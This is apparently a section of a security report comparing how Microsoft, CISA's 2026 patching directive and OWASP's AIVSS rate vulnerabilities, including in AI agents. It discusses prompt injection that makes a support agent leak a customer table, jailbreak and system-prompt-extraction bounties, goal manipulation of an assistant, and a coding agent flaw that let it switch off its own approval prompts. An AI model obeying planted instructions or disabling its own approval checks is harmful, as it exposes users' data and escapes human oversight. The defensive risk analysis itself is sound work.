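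Researchers object that the usual definition of a security flaw fits AI poorly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. The bug bounty platform Intigriti takes a middle position in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, defending CVSS for many AI security findings but favouring a customer-specific approach for AI safety.

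CyberSecTools' *0DIN AI Bug Bounty* describes a Mozilla-backed programme that pays $500 for getting past a model's refusals and $2,500 for extracting a system prompt, which Microsoft leaves out of scope. 0DIN turns findings into tests and threat intelligence for its customers, so it can profit from weaknesses it cannot fix. Its prices are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft should treat these findings as vulnerabilities. However, a system prompt can help an attacker plan the next step, for example by revealing which tools an assistant has.

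### What a rating leaves to the customer

Microsoft's method is quick and needs none of the arithmetic in OWASP's scoring system for AI agents. An analyst can rate most injection reports by establishing whether the attacker reached another user's data or powers, and whether the victim had to click. The method also keeps a report with a striking screenshot from taking priority over a less noticeable data leak, even when the screenshot is easier to understand.

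Microsoft's rating describes one report about one product and, like a CVSS Base score, leaves out the customer's environment. Microsoft cannot know whether a customer has connected the assistant to a mailbox, blocked outgoing requests or given it access to the entire customer database. A flaw rated Important could therefore be urgent at a company whose staff readily click links.

Customers also have to look for their own weaknesses in the areas that vendors exclude. A month-long Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty in early 2026 excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built, as well as vulnerabilities based on user configuration. If the online shop had built its support agent on that platform, the broad database account would have fallen under these exclusions. Microsoft could reasonably hold the shop responsible for the account, but then nobody outside the shop would rate the flaw, and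 a team that worked only from vendor ratings would never put it on the list.

A rating can also go out of date even if the flaw hasn't changed. An unrated injection finding in an assistant that can only chat could become Critical once the vendor lets the assistant read and send email. A team should reopen such findings whenever an assistant gains a tool or a new data source.

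## CISA's 2026 patching directive and the rise in AI-found vulnerabilities

On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix each known vulnerability. The deadline depends on three facts about the flaw and on whether the affected system faces the internet, which the agency knows but a vendor rating the flaw does not.

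CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is compulsory for civilian executive branch agencies. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, which reprints the directive, lists the two earlier directives it replaced. BOD 19-02 (2019) covered internet-facing systems. BOD 22-01 (2021) created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, set the same remediation timeline for every entry.

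Agencies had to start revising their policies at once, and they have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to begin meeting the new deadlines. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Four questions and the deadlines they set

CISA bases each deadline on the answers to four questions:

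- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in KEV?
- Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable software?

The table condenses the sixteen combinations that CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether the system is already compromised.

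| | Manual attack, partial control | Manual attack, total control | Automatable attack, partial control | Automatable attack, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

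The three-day deadline applies when any three of the four risk factors are present. An agency can defer a repair to the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild only if the flaw is outside KEV, the system is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. If those conditions are met, the agency can defer the repair regardless of how much control the flaw gives an attacker, so a flaw that gives full control of an internal server may go unrepaired for years.

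The check for earlier compromise, which CISA calls forensic triage, applies to flaws listed in KEV that give an attacker total control and are either exposed or automatable. The check is necessary because patching a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already exploited it.

Deadlines are counted in calendar days from when CISA adds the flaw to KEV or when the agency records it on one of its systems, whichever happens first. They also change when the facts change, so the deadline for a flaw on an internal server can move from "next upgrade" to 14 days because somebody has exploited the flaw elsewhere.

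Deferring less urgent fixes makes the short deadlines feasible. When CISA analysed the vulnerabilities at one large agency, 1% fell in the three-day tier and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. One agency is weak evidence for more than a hundred others, and an agency with many public websites could have a much larger share of urgent vulnerabilities.

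CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, with a median time of 43 days. Chris Butera of CISA defends the three-day deadline as fast but achievable, and says the agency rejected a 24-hour deadline for that reason. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section, welcomes the clearer criteria but is "dubious" that so many agencies can keep to the deadline.

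CISA set short deadlines for individual flaws even before December. In August it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in internet-facing NetScaler gateways, but two weeks for an old Linux flaw that only someone already on the machine could exploit. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported another short deadline in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, this one for flaws that could let attackers take over government web servers without a password.

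### Past exploitation, a forecast and a decision tree

CISA adds a vulnerability to KEV only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. An entry is therefore strong evidence that attackers use the flaw, but not that they have used it against a particular agency. Absence from KEV is much weaker evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice an attack and report it first. The law firm Wiley objects in Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

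EPSS uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days, based on features that have been associated with exploitation in the past. Of a hundred vulnerabilities with a score of 7%, about seven should be exploited somewhere in that period. The score does not account for the reader's own systems. EchoLeak, for example, kept a high score long after Microsoft had fixed it.

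The directive does not use EPSS, but Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos argues in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) that organisations should also take it into account. EPSS seems most useful within a tier, for example to decide which of two hundred repairs due in 14 days to start first. It adds little for a flaw already in KEV, because EPSS predicts exploitation and that flaw is already known to have been exploited.

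SSVC turns such facts into a decision through a set of questions, each with a few permitted answers. Every combination of answers leads to one action. SSVC doesn't calculate a score, so a low answer to one question cannot offset a high answer to another, and two analysts who agree on the facts get the same deadline. OWASP also plans to use SSVC with AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents.

CISA's decision tree is simple, but its four questions don't cover what a system is used for. A public server that holds benefit payments therefore gets the same deadline for the same flaw as one that holds a canteen menu.

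According to the directive, CISA publishes the answers agencies need to set a deadline for each CVE, except for exposure, which each agency must establish itself. But the security company VulnCheck found answers for only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, agencies have to judge automation and impact themselves, so two agencies may set different deadlines for the same flaw.

### A Langflow server under the directive

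Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents from ready-made components. Versions before 1.3.0 contained CVE-2025-3248, which let anyone who could connect to the server run code on it without logging in. CISA added the flaw to KEV in May 2025 and gave agencies three weeks to fix it.

Under the new rules, an agency that found an old Langflow server would first check whether it is reachable from the public internet. The flaw is already listed in KEV. The attack is automatable because a program can search for Langflow servers and send each one the same request. It also gives the attacker total control, since they can run any code they like on the server. If the server is reachable, all four factors call for urgent action, and the agency has three days to fix it and check whether it was already compromised.

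If only the agency's own staff can reach the server, the deadline is still three days with a check, because the other three factors are unchanged. Known exploitation makes a much greater difference to this internal server, which would have had 60 days before the KEV listing, than to the public one, where it only adds the check to an existing three-day deadline.

CISA listed the flaw in 2025, so on a literal reading of the rule on when the patching period starts, a vulnerable server that an agency discovers in 2027 is already overdue. In practice, the agency should treat it as an emergency.

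Checking a server for intrusion deserves as much attention as patching it. Langflow servers often hold credentials for the models and databases that their agents use. An intruder who copied those credentials could keep using them after the upgrade, just as OpenAI's agents could have kept using a stolen signing key after a patch to Artifactory. Investigators should therefore look for signs of an intrusion and replace any credentials that the server held. They should also find out what the agents on the server were allowed to do, which the directive does not require.

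### Discovery and repair in 2026

CISA said it changed the rules in 2026 because AI helps researchers and attackers find more flaws and may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. Evidence for the shorter time comes from a test in which Anthropic used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of a machine. This took under a day and cost less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

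The best public figures on AI-found vulnerabilities come from Anthropic's search of open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, which also include findings by other Claude models. The May figures in the table are from Help Net Security.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
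| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |

The high confirmation rate applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritises findings that look serious, so the other 31,590 candidates may contain more false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that "confirmed" includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

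The model's severity ratings are less reliable. Reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and only 62.4% were both real and that severe, according to OpenNET's *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО*. Of the 27 findings with CVEs in May, Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker must already hold a privileged internal credential. It is hard to determine from source code who will hold which credentials, so a team that ranks repairs by such ratings will prioritise some of the wrong ones.

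Daniel Stenberg, who created the download tool curl, considers the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing. The model found one minor security flaw in curl, according to Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic*, and he sees no evidence that it finds notably more than earlier tools. His result may be typical of well-examined projects. At Mozilla, however, Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. That difference is too large to dismiss, although the comparison is not controlled because the models examined different versions.

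The security company Tuskira calculated that about 25 verified vulnerabilities were found each day, compared with 1.5 credited repairs. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* says Tuskira divided the May totals, 1,596 reports and 97 patches, by about nine weeks.

The description of the 25 a day is wrong in two ways. First, the figure counts reports sent to maintainers. The model found candidates much faster, at about 365 a day if it produced them over the same nine weeks. Second, no one had independently verified most of the reports. OpenNET splits the total into 467 that outside firms had checked and 1,129 that Anthropic had sent unchecked at maintainers' request. The checked reports amount to about seven a day.

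The comparison was also made early, because maintainers usually have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and many had received their reports only weeks before the count. Anthropic pointed this out in May and added that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but it also accepted that the low number of patches reflected a real overload.

The later totals allow a fairer comparison than Tuskira's calculation, which gave a ratio of 16 reports to one patch. From 22 May to 2 November, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by 3.2, a ratio of between six and seven to one. The true rate of reporting was somewhat higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals. Patching has also sped up. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings in early September.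 If his count is comparable, about two thirds of all known patches came in the following two months.

Even so, reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Some of these will be false alarms or bugs that nobody needs to fix. In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner whose reports include proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Maintainers still have to test these fixes.

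Agencies do not yet know about most of this backlog, so they cannot schedule repairs for it. The programme had produced only 230 CVE records by November. As more findings are published, the deferral rule will matter more than the three-day tier, because a new finding starts outside KEV and the agency has at least 60 days unless the affected system is exposed.

### When the patch has to wait

After an upstream patch is released, organisations that use the software must still test and install it. Tuskira estimates that testing an update to an ordinary software package takes two to six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a three-day deadline. Some flaws have no patch, and Wiley says CISA's guidance does not address this situation.

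The directive nevertheless allows agencies to remediate a vulnerability by patching, shutting the system down or taking another action that eliminates it. In the tiers that require a check for compromise, agencies may complete a "remediation or mitigation action" within the three days.

Taking a system off the internet is a compensating control that can also change the deadline, because the system no longer counts as exposed. For an automatable flaw that gives total control but is not in KEV, this extends the deadline from three days to 60. The deadline for the Langflow flaw would stay the same because the flaw still has three risk factors, but disconnecting the server would still be the sensible first step while the team prepares the upgrade.

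Other compensating controls get no such credit. A server still counts as exposed even if a firewall rule blocks the attack, and CISA assesses automation and control once for each CVE, regardless of an agency's own safeguards. This prevents agencies from using untested controls to avoid deadlines. It also means that an agency that has sandboxed its Langflow server, with no useful credentials inside, has the same three-day deadline as one whose server holds credentials for every database.

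Tuskira's own method checks whether the vulnerable code runs in production, who can reach it, whether there are signs of attack and whether existing controls block the exploit. In an invented example, a critical flaw in the web server nginx seems to affect 1,200 machines, but only three use the vulnerable feature, face the public and lack a protective firewall. Those three get emergency treatment. The method saves a lot of work if the inventory is right, but one wrong entry can delay the fix for an exposed machine.

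In its vulnerability management guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends installing updates by default and treats a decision not to update as a risk that senior management must own. Prompt injection has no patch, so David C, writing for the Centre, recommends controls on what the system can do as the main defence. A team could combine the two approaches by giving each compensating control an owner, a test and an expiry date, so that temporary measures don't become permanent through neglect.

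### Weaknesses that never enter the queue

The directive identifies vulnerabilities by CVE, so it sets no deadline for fixing the online shop's two main weaknesses: a model that sometimes follows planted instructions and a database account with overly broad permissions. A scanner could report that all software on the shop's servers is up to date even while the agent is sending out the customer table.

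CISA acknowledges part of this gap, explaining that the directive concentrates on the network perimeter because attackers inside a network mostly use weak configurations and valid credentials. Those require other measures, such as dividing up the network and strengthening login checks. This is a reasonable focus for a patching directive, but an organisation that measures its security by compliance with the deadlines will not measure the weaknesses that caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach once the agents were inside.

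The exposure question also fits AI agents poorly, because it concerns who can connect to a system. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may accept no outside connections but still read web pages and bug reports written by strangers. The directive's definition does not count that laptop as publicly exposed, even though an attacker's text can reach the agent every day.

A team can still use the tree for its own findings if it adapts the questions. In the shop's case, anyone can email the agent, and a program can send thousands of emails. A successful injection reveals the whole customer table. That is close enough to total control, because CERT/CC's definition includes disclosure of all the information on a system. The finding would therefore fall in the three-day tier even without known exploitation. The shop cannot repair the model in three days, but it can restrict the database account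 to the sender's own orders. Control then becomes partial, and the rest of the work can take 14 days. A team that calculates risk as a number would raise the likelihood if it found evidence of exploitation.

The directive also covers attacks that work only some of the time. It counts a small chance of total control as partial control only if the attacker cannot reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. A support agent that answers every email allows many attempts, so a low success rate in testing would not justify a rating of partial control.

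### Several low-priority flaws on one path

CISA's table ranks each CVE separately, but attackers combine them. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, by the security company Securin, gives an example of two vulnerabilities that are not in KEV. One is in an internet-facing IBM web server, and the other is in Kerberos, the login system of a Windows network. Each looks unimportant alone, but together they let an attacker on the internet take control of the whole network.

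Securin overstates the problem when it writes that the directive would defer both. The web server is exposed, so the agency has at most 60 days to fix it, and that repair would close this path. But the Kerberos flaw could wait for the next upgrade, and until then anyone who got into the network another way, such as with a stolen password, could use it.

The flaw that let GitHub Copilot's coding agent switch off its own approval prompts would also rank low, even though those prompts were containing all of the agent's other weaknesses. Developers' laptops are not usually exposed in the directive's sense. As long as the flaw stayed out of KEV, an agency would therefore have 60 days to fix it if it considered the attack automatable, and otherwise until the next upgrade.

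Agencies can act on such paths without waiting for a higher tier. The directive requires them to fix each vulnerability as quickly as possible, and its deadlines are only the latest permitted dates, so a team that knows two flaws connect can fix the easier one first. The team has to find the connection itself, because CISA publishes its answers for individual CVEs and cannot see how an agency has connected its systems.

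## OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a vulnerability's CVSS score and raises it according to how freely the agent can act. The same database flaw therefore scores higher in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. CISA's patching deadlines do not depend on what an AI agent can do with its tools.

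*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), an assessment by the security vendor Spektion, still treated it as the current version in July.

A team can use AIVSS on a finding that has no CVE by working out a CVSS score from scratch, as OWASP does for each of its ten invented scenarios. Westcott's claim that AIVSS needs a published CVE therefore seems to be a misreading.

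The CVSS score must come from version 4.0. The published scores for EchoLeak use version 3.1, so a team would have to rescore that flaw first. Version 4.0 drops the "scope" metric, which Microsoft and NVD disagreed on, and instead rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to connected systems.

### Ten factors and two multipliers

The assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

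| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within narrow limits | Broad, powerful access, for example to cloud accounts or databases |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses natural language to find and answer things | Natural language directly drives plans and tool use |
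| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial or fragmented logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
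| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Takes on new roles freely |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The sum of the factors, from 0 to 10, goes into two formulas:

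uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total cannot exceed 10. The system rounds the total to the nearest tenth and uses the CVSS bands, in which Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets 0.97 as the default. It argues that the step from a demonstration to a real attack is very short for agents, because a prompt injection is often just a sentence and attackers can use AI to turn a description into an exploit.

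The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defences are absent or ineffective. It is 0.83 if they are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 if a team has validated them and can enforce them consistently. The default is 1.00, so a team needs evidence before it can claim a reduction.

Scoring autonomy and tools takes more judgement than the table suggests. A coding agent that asks before every command scores 0 for autonomy, even if the developer using it approves nearly every command without reading it. GitHub Copilot's agent would have scored low for the same reason, although it could switch off its own approval prompts. Assessors should therefore score the freedom an agent would have during an attack.

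The online shop's support agent clearly scores 1 for autonomy, because it sends replies without approval. For tools, one assessor might choose 1 because the database account has such broad access, and another might choose 0.5 because the agent has only two tools. With a CVSS score of 6.0 and the default multipliers, this disagreement would change the result by about 0.2.

### Tool misuse and goal manipulation, recalculated

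In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent, which then uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. The agent scores 0.5 for persistence and self-modification and 1 for everything else, which adds up to 9.0. With the default multipliers, the calculation is:

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

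score = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, or 9.9

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker shifts an online assistant's goal over a long series of conversations until the assistant gives inaccurate answers, without triggering any alarm. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and does little direct damage. The assistant has no relevant tools, but it scores 1 each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and 0.5 for autonomy, which gives a factor sum of 6.5.

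uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, or 7.1

About 70% of this score comes from the uplift. In such cases, OWASP advises teams to constrain the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. They can reduce its autonomy, restrict its tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight.

Suppose the team limits the assistant's memory to one session, improves its logs enough to trace some decisions, and stops it from changing anything but its own settings. Persistence, opacity and self-modification each fall from 1 to 0.5, and the factor sum falls from 6.5 to 5.0. The uplift is then 7.9 × 0.50 × 0.97 = 3.83, and the score drops to 5.9, which lowers the severity rating from High to Medium.

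This is good advice for prompt injection, which has no complete patch. OWASP goes further and claims that patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". That is true of partial repairs under this formula, since each point taken off the assistant's CVSS score lowers the final score by only 0.37. But a team should close a fully repaired finding rather than recalculate it, because the formula would still give a flaw in the original assistant a score of 6.3 even with a CVSS score of 0.

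The formula has the opposite problem when the CVSS score is high. Cutting the factor sum by the same 1.5 points in the tool misuse example lowers the result by less than 0.1, and even a factor sum of 0 would leave a score of 9.4. Yet removing the internal code tools could stop the attack from spreading to other systems. The result would reflect that benefit only if the team also rescored the CVSS part to account for the reduced damage to connected systems.

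Evidence of real attacks also has little effect on the scores. If attackers began exploiting both flaws, the score for goal manipulation would rise from 7.1 to 7.2 and the score for tool misuse would stay at 9.9. In CISA's tree, the same evidence can cut a deadline from 60 days to 14.

### How well the scores rank

The table shows all ten of OWASP's examples. The last column gives their scores under the earlier version 0.5, using the same inputs. That version averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the two multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, used version 0.5.

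| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.8 | Version 0.5 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
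| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

By CVSS alone, three of the ten examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS version 0.8, seven are Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so a team that did this would have seven joint first priorities. The CVSS bands rank one example above the other in 36 of the 45 possible pairs, and the AIVSS bands in only 21.

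OWASP says that the uplift can significantly reorder findings. But in its ten examples, the uplift only breaks one tie and swaps the positions of cascading failures and identity impersonation. The order barely changes because the examples have similar factor sums. All ten score 1 for opacity, and nine score 1 for autonomy.

The ratings also depend heavily on the formula. With the same inputs, the version 0.5 formula rates one example Critical, six High and three Medium. That formula could also score a finding lower than CVSS did, which version 0.8 allows only when a team claims some mitigation.

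OWASP wrote these examples to illustrate ten kinds of risk, gave most of the agents a lot of freedom and assumed weak defences throughout, so they are not a fair sample of what a company would find. Findings from many different agents would probably have a wider range of scores, but the scores for flaws in one powerful agent would still be crowded together. If an agent has the same factor scores as the one in the tool misuse example, and an exploit has been demonstrated, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical.

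A small difference in judgement can also move a finding into another severity band, and OWASP does want teams to act on differences between bands. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goal. The scale's wording seems to allow at most 0.5, since the assistant does not run code or change its tools or control flow. Scoring it 0.5 would lower the overall score to 6.7 and the rating to Medium. In the memory manipulation example, adding half a point to any factor would raise the overall score from 8.9 to 9.1, which is Critical.

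In some examples, OWASP does not score the defender's agent. For identity impersonation, it rates the autonomy and tools of the deepfake software that the attacker uses to extort a chief executive. The targeted company cannot constrain that software, so the advice about large uplifts would not help it.

All ten factors have the same weight, so accepting instructions in natural language adds as much to the sum as having full control of a cloud account. Control of the account usually lets an injection do far more damage. An agent that runs powerful commands without approval but scores 0 on everything else has a factor sum of 2.0, while the assistant with no relevant tools has 6.5.

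When OWASP surveyed contributors in December 2025, their severity rankings matched the scores poorly. They ranked access control violations as the most severe risk, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten examples, partly because its example describes a mild attack. OWASP also concludes from the survey that perceived severity depends mainly on autonomy, the limits of authorisation and connections to real systems, which would justify giving those factors more weight. However, the survey is weak evidence because the average rankings were close together and the respondents were helping to develop the system.

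AIVSS uses the same band names and thresholds as CVSS, but OWASP warns that the scores are not directly comparable. A team that also maintains ordinary software therefore cannot rank an agent finding rated 7.1 above a web server flaw rated 7.0 from the scores alone. It has to decide separately how to divide its time between agent findings and ordinary software flaws.

### One number for every layer

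OWASP's scoring system applies a single mitigation factor to all the defences around an agent. If a team shows that these defences are strong, the tool misuse score falls from 9.9 to 6.6. The reduction is the same whether the protection comes from a sandbox, an egress control or both.

One company might run the agent in a well-tested sandbox, while another adds an independent limit on outgoing traffic that would still hold if the sandbox failed. Both would get 0.67, so the second company gets no credit for the extra layer. OWASP's standard report format records the value of the factor but has no field for the defences behind it, so a reader cannot tell which layer the rating depends on. A team has to score the whole attack path to credit a second layer.

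The factor also greatly affects the ranking. Strong mitigation lowers even a score of 10.0 to 6.7, so no finding can then be higher than Medium. All ten examples would be Medium. With partial mitigation, none could be Critical.

Whether a team can claim 0.67 therefore depends on what counts as "validated". Agents at first failed to get past OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory but soon succeeded, so any team that claims 0.67 should record what it tested and when.

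Some defences can lower the score twice, because OWASP gives no rule against counting a measure as mitigation when it has already reduced a risk factor. Approval steps reduce the autonomy factor, narrow permissions reduce the tools factor, and good logs reduce the opacity factor. The changes to the assistant above lowered its score to 5.9, and a team that also claimed partial mitigation for them would get 4.9. Sandboxes and egress controls that leave the agent's own abilities unchanged count only once, as mitigation.

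OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as provisional. The scoring system's designers set it by agreement and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. They chose a floor well above zero because agents can behave in ways that testing does not anticipate. That is a reasonable argument for having a floor, but not for setting it at 0.67. With a floor of 0.71, the well-defended agent in the tool misuse example would score 7.0 and be rated High.

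### Arithmetic on ranks and double counting

CVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank vulnerabilities without measuring the distance between them. A flaw rated 8.0 should be worse than one rated 4.0, but it is not necessarily twice as bad. AIVSS nevertheless subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference.

Raising the CVSS score of identity impersonation from 7.4 to 8.0 would not change its place in the CVSS order of the ten examples, but it would raise its AIVSS score from 9.3 to 9.5, above the 9.4 for cascading failures. The AIVSS order therefore depends on the size of the gaps between CVSS scores, even though CVSS does not measure how much more severe one vulnerability is than another.

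OWASP accepts that the distances between its final scores have no fixed meaning. It tells users not to average scores and to ignore differences within a band. This prevents some misuse of the results, but calculating the scores already involves arithmetic on ordinal numbers. Many scores also fall in the same band, so users who ignore differences within bands have little basis for ranking vulnerabilities.

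*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool for a separate method based on the same risks, avoids this arithmetic. It lists each combination of a vulnerability and a risk factor, then sorts them first by whether assessors have confirmed the factor and second by CVSS severity. This is mathematically sound, but it puts a Low vulnerability with a confirmed factor ahead of a Critical one that nobody has evaluated. A team with unfinished assessments could spend its time on the wrong repairs.

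AIVSS may also count the same danger twice. When assessors rate CVSS's impact on connected systems, OWASP tells them to count everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and links to other agents. The tools, identity and multi-agent factors then add to the score again for largely the same access.

In the cascading failures example, a message passes through one agent and disrupts others. The CVSS score of 7.1 already includes high damage to those agents. OWASP then adds 1 for multi-agent links and 0.5 for tools, partly because downstream agents have broader access. Without these two additions, the score would be 8.9 instead of 9.4, and the rating would be High instead of Critical.

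The effect shrinks as the CVSS score rises, because there is less of the gap left to fill. Removing the tools, identity and multi-agent factors from the tool misuse example lowers its score only from 9.9 to 9.7. A defender of the method could also argue that the factors instead measure how easily an agent would use its reach without anyone stopping it. That argument is convincing for autonomy, but less so for tools and links to other agents.

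### The planned decision tree

OWASP is working with partners on a version of SSVC for agents, which is meant to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft, uses three criteria: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much power the agent has, and how much harm a compromise could do to the organisation.

The draft calls an agent a "copilot" if its actions are heavily constrained, a person oversees them, and it has no permission to run code. A "specialist" has significant autonomy in one field. A "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic. "Out-of-cycle" means ahead of the normal schedule.

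| Agent and possible harm | No known exploit | Public exploit | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist, contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist, significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
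| Specialist, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

The tree uses no arithmetic and gives real attacks much more influence than AIVSS does. It also includes the system's purpose as a factor, which CISA's tree leaves out. The assistant in the goal manipulation example would probably count as a copilot with contained harm, so its repair could wait for the normal schedule. The tool misuse flaw would need at least an out-of-cycle repair if the possible harm was significant, and an immediate one if the agent was a prime mover and the harm was critical.

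But the AIVSS score is not one of the three inputs. A team that used both methods would get two answers, with no rule for combining them. CERT/CC's method also has no question about defensive layers. A sandbox would change the outcome only if it reduced the agent's power or the possible harm enough to move the agent into another category.

### Use outside OWASP

There is little independent evidence about version 0.8. *Beyond the Mandate* comes closest to a trial, but it used the older version of AIVSS. It scored 48 threats to the payment protocol separately for each way of deploying it, and eight were rated High in at least one deployment. Scoring each deployment separately is good practice because the same protocol can be riskier in one system than in another. The paper did not test whether higher scores correspond to greater harm, or whether other assessors would reach the same scores.

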